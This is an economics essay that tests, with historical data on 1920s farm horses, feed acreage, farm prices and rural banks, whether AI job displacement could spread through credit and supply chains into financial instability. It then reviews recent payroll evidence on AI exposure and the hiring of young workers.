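# How AI displacement could spread through credit and supply chains into financial instability

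## The question and the comparison with horses

Displacement happens when a machine takes over tasks that a worker was paid to do. Debate about displacement by artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concerns how many workers will lose their jobs and how soon they will find others. But workers also rent homes, buy from shops and repay loans, and a household that loses its pay soon spends less on all of these. If AI sharply cut demand for some kinds of work, the damage could spread from the workers to the businesses that sell to them, then to the lenders of both, and then to the people who fund those lenders. The question is how likely this is and how far the damage would spread.

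Writers on this question often cite the American horse as a precedent. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode found in *Reshaping the Landscape* that growing feed for horses and mules took about 93 million acres of cropland in 1915, the peak year. Between 1880 and 1920, working animals ate the output of roughly 27 percent of harvested American cropland. Then cars, trucks and tractors replaced the animals, and the land that had fed them needed another use. American farming went into a depression in the 1920s, and many rural banks closed. Some authors count the loss of the horse among the causes.

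### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Demand for an input collapses. Machines take over so much of some kind of work that buyers want far fewer of the horses, or far fewer hours of the labor, that used to do it.
2. The fall reaches those who supply it. Feed growers and harness makers lived on derived demand, which is demand for something only because buyers use it to make or run something else. A human worker has suppliers too: the shops and landlords that serve the household, and the firms that house and equip the job.
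3. Incomes fall against fixed debts. The supplier or the worker earns less and owes the same, and some of them default, meaning that they fail to pay a loan as agreed.
4. Losses and withdrawals reach lenders. Banks and funds lose money on the loans, and the people who finance them start to take their money out.
5. The trouble becomes general. Lending and payments fail even in places that never depended on the displaced horses or workers.

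Debt turns a bad year into a financial problem. A farmer who clears $1,500 a year before paying $600 in mortgage interest has $900 left to live on. If crop prices drop and the farm clears only $700, the interest is still $600 and the family has $100. A fall in income of a little over half has cut what the family can spend by almost nine tenths.

Each premise matters only if the ones before it hold. Someone who gave each of the five premises a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole argument about a 17 percent chance (0.7 to the fifth power). The process could stop at any step. Cheaper work may attract so many new buyers that demand for it holds up. Suppliers may find a new use for their released capacity, meaning the land, buildings or equipment that served the displaced worker or animal. For example, a farmer can switch a field from oats to wheat, though the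 wheat then needs a buyer. Borrowers may have savings, lenders may have enough money of their own to absorb the losses, and a lender may fail without hurting any other. Even if the process stops partway, it can still do damage, as when a county loses its farms and its bank while the national financial system keeps working.

### From Leontief's horses to Microsoft's

Wassily Leontief, who made the comparison famous, won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973 for the input-output table, which records how much each industry buys from every other. In an example on Econlib, shoe production rises by 10 percent, and the table gives an estimate of the extra leather, labor and machinery that shoemakers will need. The same calculation can estimate the fall in derived demand when production shrinks. But it assumes that the mix of inputs needed to make a shoe stays the same, which is a problem here because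 displacement changes that mix.

Leontief had published his comparison with horses by December 1966, though writers tend to date it to 1983. It appeared in The New York Review of Books, in his review of a report by a federal commission on automation. The commission held that if overall demand stayed high enough, the only technological unemployment left would be among workers who could not or would not move to growing industries. Leontief answered with a fable. About 20 million horses had work in 1910. Their numbers had always risen, their hours on the farm were getting shorter (1,846 a year in 1890, 1,638 in 1920), and they were eating more oats per head. An imagined National (Horse) Commission sitting in 1907 would have extended these trends and calculated how much extra demand would keep every horse employed. No amount of government spending could have saved those jobs once engines did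 the work more cheaply.

Leontief also wrote that carriage and harness makers died out, and that sales of oats and forage, once worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year, shrank to almost nothing. But his main concern was how income is divided between people who sell their labor and people who own capital. He remarked that a horse that owned stocks and bonds would have prospered long after the draft animals had lost their jobs.

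Leontief returned to the comparison with horses over several years. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), an article based on his testimony to Congress, he used it to show how little a productivity figure can mean. If each year's harvest is divided by a shrinking number of horses, output per horse rises even as horses become useless. His chapter in the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), reprinted by the blog Fabius Maximus (2015), adds an argument about wages. Cutting a horse's oats could delay its replacement by a tractor, but only for a while, because tractors keep improving and a horse needs a minimum ration to survive. Leontief wanted shorter hours and income support, and he thought people could get them because, unlike horses, they can vote.

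Debt plays no part in the 1966, 1979 and 1983 texts. In a 1982 *Scientific American* essay, Leontief even called the mechanization of a prosperous Iowa farm over the previous half century "smooth and practically painless", because the family that lost wages also owned the machines. Timothy Taylor, in the Conversable Economist post *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), objected that this family had stayed on the farm. Farming employed 25 to 30 percent of American workers at the start of that half century and 2 to 3 percent at the end, so about nine in ten of the neighbors had left. The half century also starts around 1932, so Leontief's family had already kept its land through the 1920s. Taylor also objected that the steady rise in unemployment Leontief feared after 1982 never came, although inequality did grow.

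In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), the MIT researchers Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee accepted that technology can let consumption grow without more employment. This happened with horses and mules, whose numbers in the United States fell from more than 21 million in 1900 to three million by 1960. They doubted that people would follow, because people want some services from other people and, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and even revolt. These differences matter to lenders because income support won by voting, or a share in the profits of the machines, would help displaced workers keep up their mortgage payments.

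Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and his colleague Carol Ann Browne extended the comparison to the wider economy in their essay *The Day the Horse Lost Its Job*. It begins with the last run of New York City's fire horses in December 1922, then turns to the trades that depended on horses. The number of American companies building carriages fell from 13,800 in 1890 to 90 in 1920. Smith and Browne wrote that fewer horses meant less demand for feed, which contributed to the farm depression of the 1920s, and that weak farming then held back the whole economy in the 1930s. They supported this with a 1933 statement by the Census Bureau, and even connected the disappearance of horses from Broadway with falling share prices on Wall Street.

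Smith and Browne wanted to show that the indirect effects of a technology are hard to foresee, and some of their examples are positive. Buyers were paying for 75 percent of cars in installments by 1924, so the car helped to create the consumer credit industry, and the consultancy McKinsey estimated that the car added a net 6.9 million American jobs between 1910 and 1950. The essay is written for a general audience and is careless in places (its figure of 20 million cars built in 1923 is roughly five times too high). Its short passage on farming doesn't estimate how far feed demand or crop prices fell, and it moves from feed to the national economy without mentioning farm mortgages or rural banks. So Leontief supplies the first two premises, Smith and Browne jump from there to something like the fifth, and the evidence on debts and lenders has to come from other sources.

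Displaced workers look like a greater risk to lenders than displaced horses were, because workers borrow, hold deposits and buy things. Any financial damage from the loss of horses in the 1920s had to pass through the people who fed and equipped them, whereas a worker's job loss can affect a lender directly. It can also reduce other firms' sales, and *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten equal firms sell to each other's workers, and that replacing one worker saves a firm $30,000 a year but reduces spending by $50,000, spread equally across the ten firms. A firm that replaces one worker saves $30,000 and loses $5,000 in sales, so it goes ahead. If all ten do so, each saves $30,000 and loses $50,000 in sales. In the extreme version of the model, where every task is equally easy to automate, every firm replaces its entire workforce, although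 all would earn higher profits if all held back. The model shows that such a trap is logically possible, but its size depends on how much spending displaced workers actually give up, which varies with how fast they find new work and what support they get meanwhile.

### How a bank gets into trouble

The later premises need some banking vocabulary, which a small imaginary bank can supply. Say that it lends to farmers and that its balance sheet, the list of what it owns and where the money came from, looks like this:

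| What the bank owns | | Where the money came from | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loans to farmers | $800,000 | Deposits | $900,000 |
| Government bonds | $100,000 | Capital | $100,000 |
| Cash | $100,000 | | |
| Total | $1,000,000 | Total | $1,000,000 |

Capital is what the owners would keep if the bank collected everything it was owed and repaid its depositors. Leverage is the ratio of the bank's assets to its capital, in this case 10 to 1. At that ratio, a 10 percent loss on its assets leaves the owners with nothing.

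Now suppose that farmers who owe $160,000, a fifth of the loans, default. The bank holds their land as collateral, which is property that a lender may take if the borrower defaults. If the land sells for half of what the farmers owed, the bank loses $80,000 and survives with $20,000 of capital. If land prices have dropped further and the land sells for only 35 percent of the debt, the bank loses $104,000. It then owns $896,000 and owes $900,000, so it is insolvent, meaning it could not repay everyone even with unlimited time. The same farmers default in both cases, so the price of land determines whether the bank survives. Economists can call this route, in which losses on loans weaken the lender, the asset-side channel.

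A bank can also run short of cash while all its loans are good. Suppose no farmer has defaulted, but a rumor leads depositors to withdraw $300,000 in a week. The bank has $200,000 in cash and bonds, and the rest of its money is in farm loans that will be repaid over years. It can sell loans to raise the other $100,000, but a buyer who knows the sale is urgent may offer half price. At that price, the bank must sell $200,000 of sound loans and loses $100,000, its entire capital. The next withdrawal that forces it to sell loans at half price will make it insolvent. This is the funding channel, in which lenders weaken because depositors or other funders take their money out.

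A central bank can stop that second kind of failure by lending cash against sound loans. The Federal Reserve, which opened in 1914, could lend this way to its member banks, but many small rural banks had never joined. The country also had no federal deposit insurance, which gives depositors a reason to keep their money in the bank.

Even a few hundred bank failures do not necessarily amount to systemic stress, which is trouble that stops the financial system as a whole from lending and making payments. Failures can become systemic when lenders hold deposits with each other, when forced sales lower the value of land and loans that healthier lenders hold, or when frightened depositors cannot tell good banks from bad ones and withdraw from both.

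### American farming and banking, 1914 to 1933

The argument draws on the 1920s record throughout. *The Yeoman's Portfolio* (2026) shows that tractors were nearly absent from American farms in 1910 and spread rapidly after the First World War, while horses and mules steadily declined.

- 1914–1918: War in Europe pushes demand for American farm products beyond supply. Prices rise, and farmers borrow to expand. Rural states and towns borrow as well, for roads and schools.
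- 1919 to early 1920: Prices stay high after the armistice, and farmland reaches boom prices.
- Mid-1920 to 1921: Farm prices fall by about half in roughly a year. The debts from the boom remain, and so do the taxes that pay for the roads and schools.
- 1921–1929: Crop prices recover part of the loss, but land goes on getting cheaper. Many farms are worth less than the mortgage on them, lenders foreclose, and rural banks close every year of the decade. Most of the economy outside farming grows.
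- 1929–1932: The stock market crashes in October 1929. Farm prices collapse a second time, and from late 1930 waves of bank failures hit cities as well as the countryside.
- 1933: In March President Franklin Roosevelt closes every bank in the country for about a week. Congress passes farm relief in May and creates federal deposit insurance in June.

The history blog Roads to the Great War (2023) describes the boom-time borrowing and the foreclosures, and dates the start of the Great Depression for farmers to the 1920s. Its claim that anyone with money in a failed rural bank lost their savings goes too far, since the receivers who wound up such banks usually repaid depositors some of what they were owed. Repayment could take years, and until then families could not spend the money or use it to keep up a mortgage at another bank.

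## Whether replacing horses lowered farm prices

One explanation for the farm depression of the 1920s is that tractors freed land that had been used to feed horses. In 1915 farm horses ate oats and hay grown on the farm, so those crops never reached a market. A farmer who replaced a horse with a tractor bought gasoline or kerosene instead and could sell what the field produced. Farmers could therefore bring more food to market without plowing new land. This explains the depression only if the increase was large enough to lower prices and came before they fell.

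### From horse feed to crops for sale

An average work horse ate the yearly produce of about 3.5 acres of crops and 1.8 acres of pasture, and a colt under three years old ate about half as much. *Changing Technology and Employment in Agriculture* (Hopkins, 1941) reports these figures, which came at the end of a long federal study of farm machinery. The crop acres grew mostly hay and oats, with some corn. Eight horses therefore took up about 28 acres of cropland that brought in no money.

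Cars and trucks released a large part of this land, much of it in places where tractors were never used. Olmstead and Rhode, in *Reshaping the Landscape*, count about 3.5 million horses off the farm in 1910, 2.1 million in 1920 and only 380,000 in 1925. Between 1915 and 1930, the land used to feed animals working in cities and mines fell from 14 million acres to 2 million, while the land used to feed farm animals fell from 79 million to 63 million. Animals off the farm had used about a seventh of the feed land but accounted for 12 of the 28 million acres released.

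It is less clear how many farm horses tractors replaced. Cavert (1930), in *Sources of Power on Minnesota Farms*, surveyed 538 farms for the University of Minnesota and found that the average tractor had displaced two horses. The United States had about 246,000 farm tractors in 1920, according to the census totals in Southeast AgNet's *From Horsepower to Tractor Power*, and 920,000 by 1930. If Minnesota was typical, the tractors added in the 1920s displaced about 1.3 million horses, roughly a fifth of the horses that farms lost in that decade. Hopkins put the tractor's share much higher, crediting it with over 60 percent of the labor that farmers saved on the care of horses between 1909 and 1938. Replacing a horse freed the same amount of oat land whether a car or a tractor replaced it, but the tractor's share affects when the land was freed, because cars spread earlier than tractors.

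The remaining horses also ate less, because cars had taken over the trips to town and tractors some of the heavy plowing. Cavert compared farm accounts and found that New York farmers gave each horse 21 percent less grain in 1922–26 than in 1914–18. Minnesota farmers cut the grain ration by 42 percent between 1904–07 and 1920–24, though the farms that kept such accounts were probably more mechanized than most.

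Farmers mostly kept the released land in use, but they had more trouble selling some of what it produced. In *Economic Bases for the Agricultural Adjustment Act*, Ezekiel and Bean (1933), then economic advisers in the Roosevelt administration, reported that much of the feed went to hogs and cattle, and that farmers were also learning to get more meat from each bushel. Foreign buyers were taking less pork, so the extra meat had to sell at home for less. Some of the feed went into producing milk, eggs and poultry, and city families with rising incomes bought more of these every year until 1929 without prices having to fall.

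### Checking the 55 million acres

Christopher Kennedy, who studies energy systems at the University of Victoria in Canada, makes the largest recent claim. In *How an Energy Transition Underlay the Great Depression* (2026), he argues that the change from coal to oil brought on the Depression, in part because tractors created a glut of farmland. He reports that feed for 20.1 million horses and 5.7 million mules took 90 million acres in 1920, a quarter of the 360 million that farmers harvested. By 1930 the number of horses had fallen to 13.7 million, while the number of mules had hardly changed.

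To find the net land left for domestic use, Kennedy then starts with harvested cropland and subtracts the land that fed horses and mules and the land that grew crops for export. This net area rose by 55 million acres, or 26.2 percent, over the decade, while the population grew by 15.6 percent. In his summary, he attributes the whole 26 percent increase to tractors replacing horses.

The figure of 55 million acres is too high. Farms lost about 6.3 million horses, which at 3.5 acres each would have released 22 million acres, two fifths of that figure. Even 22 million is on the high side, because some of the missing animals were colts, which needed less feed. City horses add a few million acres. Kennedy gives 90 million acres of feed land for 1920, and Olmstead and Rhode give 65 million for 1930, a drop of 25 million for all horses and mules, on and off the farm.

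The rest had nothing to do with horses. Kennedy himself notes that the land growing crops for export shrank by 21 million acres. Farmers also harvested more land in total: the census figures in Hopkins rise from 349 million acres for the 1919 crop to 359 million for the 1929 crop. Together, these changes come within a million acres of Kennedy's figure:

| Why net land for domestic use grew, 1920 to 1930 | Million acres |
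| --- | --- |
| Less feed for horses and mules | 25 |
| Fewer crops grown for export | 21 |
| More cropland harvested | 10 |
| Total | 56 |

More people needed some of that land. Kennedy's percentages imply that about 210 million acres served domestic consumers in 1920. Keeping up with a population 15.6 percent larger would have taken another 33 million, which leaves a surplus of about 22 million acres. On this reckoning the 25 million acres released by horses would not have been enough to create a surplus on their own, because population growth would have absorbed them all. But if horses had kept eating as they did in 1920, the lost exports and the extra cropland would not have created one either. (The reckoning treats every acre as equal and assumes that people went on needing the same amount of land each, so it is only a rough guide.)

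Estimates from the 1920s are of the same order as the 25 million. Those Cavert collected range from 15 million acres for 1918 to 1928 up to 21 million for 1920 to 1928, but they counted only the animals that had gone. Cavert added the grain saved by feeding the remaining animals less and got about 28 million acres by 1929, nearly 8 percent of the country's cropland. He also tried the larger Minnesota cut in rations, which gave 34 million, but rejected that figure as too high.

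### How far the extra crops could push prices down

The elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity is −0.6, a 1 percent price cut leads people to buy only 0.6 percent more. So if farmers bring 6 percent more to market, the price has to fall by about 10 percent (6 divided by 0.6) for all of it to sell.

Hopkins took the estimated price elasticity of demand for corn, −0.6, from a 1937 Iowa study, which gave a slightly lower estimate for hogs. If farmers sell 106 percent of the normal crop at 90 percent of the normal price, they earn about 95 percent of their normal income.

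Demand for farm products as a whole is probably even less elastic. When pork gets cheaper, a family buys more of it partly by buying less beef, which can't happen if every food gets cheaper at once. Ezekiel and Bean also pointed out that people can eat only so much. A cut in the retail price lowers the farmer's price by a larger percentage, because the costs of transport and processing barely change. If a shopper pays 10 cents, the farmer might get 4 cents and the railroad, mill and shop the other 6. If the retail price then falls by a tenth, to 9 cents, and those 6 cents stay the same, the farmer gets 3 cents, a quarter less. Hopkins doubted the statistical methods behind the elasticities of his day and gave no figure for all farm products together. The −0.3 in the table below is an assumption, used to show what happens if demand is half as elastic as it was for corn.

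The 22 million acres that farm horses released were about 6 percent of all 360 million harvested acres. But horses and mules had been eating the crops from 90 million of those acres, so the released land was about 8 percent of the 270 million acres that had supplied people at home and abroad.

| Extra supply from 22 million acres | Price fall if elasticity is −0.6 | Price fall if elasticity is −0.3 |
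| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 percent (of all cropland) | 10 percent | 20 percent |
| 8 percent (of cropland not feeding horses) | 14 percent | 27 percent |

The second row is the better measure because it compares the extra crops with those already on the market. Each figure is the difference, after ten years, between the actual price and what the price would have been if the horses had stayed and nothing else had changed.

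Exports make the true gap smaller. American wheat was a small part of the world's supply, so farmers could sell more of it abroad without moving the world price much, and Ezekiel and Bean judged that demand for cotton was far more elastic abroad than at home. But farmers didn't offset the surplus by planting less. The acreage of thirteen leading crops was 321 million in both 1920 and 1925, and 327 million in 1930. A farmer who grows less on his own loses income without raising the price, so farmers usually responded to low prices by trying to sell more.

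The same logic led farmers to keep buying tractors. In an invented example, two farms each have 100 acres of crops and eight horses that eat the produce of 28 acres. At $20 an acre, each farm takes in $1,440 from the other 72 acres. Then enough farmers buy tractors to push the price down to $18. The first farmer replaces four horses with a tractor, sells the crops from 86 acres and takes in $1,548. The second keeps all eight horses and takes in $1,296. The tractor brings the first farmer $252 a year more than he would have had without it, before he pays for the machine and its fuel, and the second loses a tenth of his income without changing anything. This resembles the trap of the ten firms that laid off each other's customers. Cavert observed at the time that tractors were meeting a real need of many individual farmers while adding to the surplus that hurt farmers as a whole.

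Hopkins calculated that replacing horses between 1909 and 1938 had freed 33 million acres of cropland, enough to feed about 16 million people. He thought this had kept food from becoming more expensive for consumers as the population grew.

### Who blamed the loss of horses at the time

The idea that horses held up the price of grain was familiar by the early 1920s. Howard, the president of the American Farm Bureau Federation, told Illinois farmers to use horses more and tractors less, because the horses would eat the surplus grain at home. A newspaper editorial, *Farmers Would Make a Mistake*, reported his advice and described a retreat from machinery as about the most harmful proposal ever made to farmers.

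The Horse Association of America, a lobbying group, argued instead that tractors had caused many of the farm bankruptcies of the early 1920s, because farmers who used to grow their own power and fuel now had to pay cash for both. The data weigh against this claim about farmers' costs. Only 3.6 percent of farms had a tractor in 1920 and 7.4 percent in 1925. Olmstead and Rhode calculate in *Reshaping the Landscape* that even in 1955, when most farms had one, tractors accounted for only about 6 percent of farmers' spending on production and living. During the Depression, Time reported that the association's secretary, Wayne Dinsmore, had toured Illinois and Iowa and announced that he had found 18 horses at field work for every tractor. Dinsmore was a propagandist for the horse, so his count needs some caution, but the replacement was plainly far from complete.

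Cavert thought the shrinking demand for feed had contributed more to the farm depression than people generally realized. His evidence was the 28 million acres, but he did not estimate their effect on prices. He was writing in February 1930, before the second collapse.

Three years later, the federal government also linked the loss of horses to lower farm prices. The 1933 statement that Smith and Browne cited comes from a special study of the farm horse in the Census Bureau's *1930 Census of Agriculture*. That study, Pettet (1933), *Horses. 15th census of United States*, spends 84 pages on the causes and effects of the fall in the number of work animals. The Census Bureau had the best count of horses in the country, but a count can't separate their effect on prices from the effects of everything else that had gone wrong by 1933, and an official writing that year had good reason to look for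 causes. The statement is good evidence that informed people believed in the link, but weak evidence of how strong the link was.

Olmstead and Rhode, writing in 2001 with much better data, concluded that the tractor's effect on the supply of land "almost surely depressed crop and livestock prices" and contributed to the upheavals of the years between the wars. They inferred this from the acreage and the general shape of demand. Their article is about why and how fast farmers adopted the tractor, and they did not estimate how far prices fell.

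### The price collapse of 1920 and 1921

The dates are the biggest problem for the claim that losing horses caused the farm depression. In the year to June 1921, oats lost 65 percent of their price and corn lost 72 percent. The table sets Cavert's figures for horses and mules on farms beside the gross farm income that Ezekiel and Bean reported:

| Year | Horses and mules on farms (millions) | Gross farm income (billions of dollars) |
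| --- | --- | --- |
| 1919 | 26.5 | 16.9 |
| 1920 | 25.3 | 13.6 |
| 1921 | 24.7 | 8.9 |
| 1923 | 23.6 | 11.0 |
| 1925 | 22.2 | 12.0 |
| 1927 | 20.8 | 11.6 |
| 1929 | 19.4 | 11.9 |

Farm income fell by almost half between 1919 and 1921, while the number of horses and mules fell by 7 percent. About three quarters of the decline in horses and mules between 1919 and 1929 came after 1921, and farm income rose by a third from 1921 to 1929.

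Farms lost about 600,000 horses and mules between 1920 and 1921, and cities were losing about 350,000 horses a year. At 3.5 acres per animal, that freed about 3.3 million acres, or 1.2 percent of the cropland that wasn't feeding horses. With the two elasticities used above, this would lower prices by 2 to 4 percent. Farm horses and mules ate about 44 percent of the oat crop, according to a calculation in Cavert's bulletin, so losing 600,000 of 25.3 million animals would cut demand for oats by about 1 percent. That also implies a price fall of 2 to 4 percent, but the price of oats fell by 65 percent. Cotton prices collapsed in the same months, even though horses didn't eat cotton.

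Even these estimates are probably too high. According to *Reshaping the Landscape*, the number of farm horses and mules aged three and over kept rising until 1923, two years after prices hit bottom, so the earlier decline was in young animals, which ate less. Feed land had already fallen from 93 million acres in 1915 to 90 million in 1920, while farm prices soared. Grain dealers in 1920 also had no reason to mark prices down in anticipation of the tractor, because they had to sell the oats they bought within a season or two, and the number of horses in 1929 would not affect those sales.

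In the short run, farm prices affected tractor sales more than tractors affected farm prices. According to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, the crash in farm prices cut tractor sales drastically in 1920 and 1921, and they picked up again after Henry Ford cut the price of his small Fordson tractor from $625 to $395 in 1922. The Fordson was good at plowing but too low and heavy to weed between rows of growing corn or cotton, so its owner still needed horses. White dates the wholesale replacement of the horse from the mid-1920s, when International Harvester brought out the Farmall, a tractor that could both plow and weed. Cheap feed also made horses cheaper to keep. The real price of a grown horse in 1925 was less than half its 1915 level, and Olmstead and Rhode argue that these falling costs let horses compete for longer than they otherwise could have.

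Farm prices collapsed because the money foreign buyers could spend had fallen sharply. American food exports had more than doubled during the war and stayed at more than twice their pre-war volume through the 1921–22 season, so foreigners were still buying the grain in 1921, but they were paying far less for it. The crash is often blamed on the recovery of Europe's farms, which Ezekiel and Bean describe, while Canada, Argentina and Australia kept the land they had added, some 26 million acres by 1920. But Europe's recovery was slow. Europe outside Russia had 210 million acres in its main crops in 1920 and 240 million in 1925, and it returned to its pre-war level of 250 million only in 1930.

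Monetary tightening fits the dates better than the replacement of horses does. The Federal Reserve had kept interest rates low while the Treasury was selling war bonds. In January 1920 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York raised the rate it charged member banks from 4.75 to 6 percent, and in June to 7 percent. This gave dealers who had borrowed to hold grain or cotton a strong reason to sell, and prices began to fall that summer. Almost every commodity fell in price, and overall wholesale prices dropped by more than two fifths within a year or so. A shock to credit and spending explains why the fall was so broad, which a surplus of oats can't. It is hard to say how much of the fall came from the Federal Reserve and how much from the slump in European buying, since tighter credit in New York also made it harder for Europeans to borrow dollars.

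### The slow recovery after 1921

The loss of horses is a much more plausible explanation for the years that followed. Farm income recovered part of its loss by 1925 and then stopped growing. In Ezekiel and Bean's figures, national income rose from $82 billion in 1925 to $88 billion in 1928, while the farmers' share fell from 11.1 to 9.3 percent. They found that the combined purchasing power of grain and meat animals was below its prewar level in every year but one after 1920. Land no longer needed to feed horses added to the supply of these products.

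The gap of 14 to 27 percent in the table of elasticities built up gradually between 1920 and 1930. Exports would make it smaller, perhaps below 10 percent for wheat and cotton, whose prices depended on world markets. Farmers sold oats, hay and corn almost entirely within the country, so the loss of horses may have been the main reason demand for those crops was weak.

For wheat and pork, lost exports look more important. Wheat shipments to Europe fell from over 160 million bushels in 1921 to 60 million in 1929. Congress made this worse by raising tariffs in 1921 and 1922, which made it harder for Europeans to earn the dollars to buy American food. Private American loans filled the gap for a while, but Ezekiel and Bean note that speculation at home drew that money away after 1927.

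The loss of horses is also a poor explanation for the second collapse, after 1929, which is the one Kennedy mainly wants to explain. Kennedy's own price table puts farm products at 103.9 in October 1929, on a scale where 1926 is 100, so prices had risen slightly in three years even though horses had been disappearing for most of a decade. By February 1933 the index had fallen 61 percent, to 40.9.

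The number of horses on farms fell from about 14 million in 1929 to 12 million in 1933, which released about 7 million more acres and could account for a price fall of 4 to 8 percent. Over roughly the same four years, the income of city consumers fell by 46 percent and the volume of farm exports by 34 percent, while farm output fell by less than 5 percent. Kennedy's claim that inelastic demand turns a modest surplus into a large fall in price is better supported. But inelastic demand also magnifies the effect on price when customers have less to spend, and after 1929 the fall in what they could spend was many times larger than the surplus from the land horses no longer needed.

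## How far and how fast AI is cutting demand for particular work

A human job is usually a mixture of tasks, and AI may take over some, speed up others and leave the rest unchanged, whereas engines eventually replaced horses in almost all their work. The first premise, that demand for some kind of work collapses, therefore has to be tested job by job.

Economists usually start from AI exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. In a measure that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, a task counts in full if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and as half a task if the model would need extra software to do so. If a job has 20 tasks, and a model could halve the time on its own for 8 tasks and with extra software for another 6, the job scores 11 out of 20, or 55 percent.

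A high exposure score is not a forecast of job loss. Moder and Pommer (2026) note in *AI and the US labour market* that computer programmers and computer science teachers have the same exposure on one index. Programmers are at greater risk of replacement, because AI is more useful for helping teachers than for doing their teaching.

### Three outcomes for an exposed job

Three invented examples show why demand can rise or fall. In the first, which is most like the case of the horse, a phone company receives a million customer calls a year, and each takes an agent 12 minutes, for a total of 200,000 hours. If AI settles 40 percent of the calls, the company needs only 120,000 hours. Customers don't ring more often just because their calls are cheaper to answer, so demand for agents falls by the full 40 percent.

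AI can make software so much cheaper that buyers want far more of it. Suppose a booking system takes 600 hours to build and costs $60,000, and 100 small businesses buy one each year. If AI cuts the work to 360 hours and the price to $36,000, developers need 167 customers a year to keep their 60,000 hours, so a 40 percent price cut has to raise sales by 67 percent. With 200 customers they would work 72,000 hours, and with 130 they would work 46,800. Americans didn't eat that much more when food got cheaper, but they may well want that much more software.

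AI can also create tasks. A bank's compliance officer might save 12 hours a week because AI drafts the routine reports. But if the bank also starts screening loan applications with AI, someone has to check the decisions and answer the regulator's questions about them. If that takes 16 hours a week, the bank needs four more hours of the officer's time than before, or a tenth of a 40-hour week.

Some evidence suggests that AI is also creating jobs. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in summer 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6 percent said they had found a job that did not exist before AI. Three percent is fewer than 40 people, so neither figure is precise. The survey also misses people who failed to get a job because an employer never advertised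 it, and the payroll evidence suggests that such unadvertised jobs account for most of the effect.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms employing over 26 million people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed a fixed set of these firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared headcounts with those of November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

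Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations by about 4 percent. The study found no sign of widespread job loss. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. This shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the exposed jobs rose by about 10 percent.

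This is a large effect on a small group. Fewer than 100 of every 1,000 employees in the sample were aged 22 to 25, and about 57 percent of them held the more exposed jobs. Rounding the group up to 100 gives 57 such jobs. If these had grown as fast as the less exposed ones, there would now be 63, but there are 51. The shortfall of 12 is a little over 1 percent of all employment at these firms.

This decline came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell, at least as much in exposed jobs as in others. For lenders this is a milder shock than layoffs, since someone who was never hired is less likely to have a mortgage that depended on the job. However, Hyman and colleagues, cited in the payroll study, found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college-educated workers in California.

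Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of what people ask its model Claude to do. They found that employment of young workers fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to Claude, but found no such pattern where users mostly work with its help. This is some of the better evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason a general hiring slowdown would affect the two groups of occupations differently.

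### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and many firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. Either could have reduced hiring later, even without AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argued that the payroll pattern is not an early sign of AI job loss and suggested interest rates as an alternative explanation.

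The payroll study tested this by controlling for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. Among workers aged 22 to 25, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The gap also kept widening after interest rates peaked. However, the test is weaker than it looks because the sensitivity figures predate 2020 and mainly reflect industries that make or build things, so they may miss how expensive credit affected consultancies and software firms in 2022.

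Over-hiring explains part of the fall in young workers' employment in exposed jobs. In firms with data back to 2018, young workers in the most exposed jobs gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed by mid-2020, partly because the pandemic hit office workers less hard than waiters and shop staff. They have since lost about 30 points. The first 13 reversed the pandemic gain, returning the gap to its 2018–19 level by November 2022, and the other 17 or so came later. A correction could overshoot, but it would be odd for that to last more than three years. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations makes little difference to the result.

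Remote work is harder to rule out as a cause. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming points out that junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. He suspects remote work, which makes beginners harder to train. Allowing for remote work narrows the payroll gap only from about 18 points to 15, but Lambert and Schindler, using online career profiles and job advertisements, found that it accounts for much more.

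Two other results should lower confidence in the 19 percent figure. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the gap between the top and bottom fifths, to about 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. It is unclear whether the adjusted gap is more accurate. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for graduate share removes part of AI's effect. If the pandemic instead damaged graduates' schooling or job prospects, the smaller gap is closer to the truth.

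The employment gap for young workers also depends on who is in the sample. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP firms but 2 points in the Census Bureau's large national survey, where the margin of error includes zero. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than the average employer. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) traces most of the discrepancy to education, health care and public administration. AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, but the national effect could be much smaller than the headline figure.

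### The ECB's estimate for all ages

In the European Central Bank's June 2026 bulletin, Moder and Pommer sorted the occupations of American workers of every age by substitution risk. The risk is high when a job is highly exposed to AI and AI has little scope to help the worker. Between 2019 and 2025, employment fell by more than 4 percent in high-risk jobs, such as graphic design, and rose by 13 percent in low-risk jobs, such as electrical work. High-risk jobs fell from 35 percent of all employment to 33 percent.

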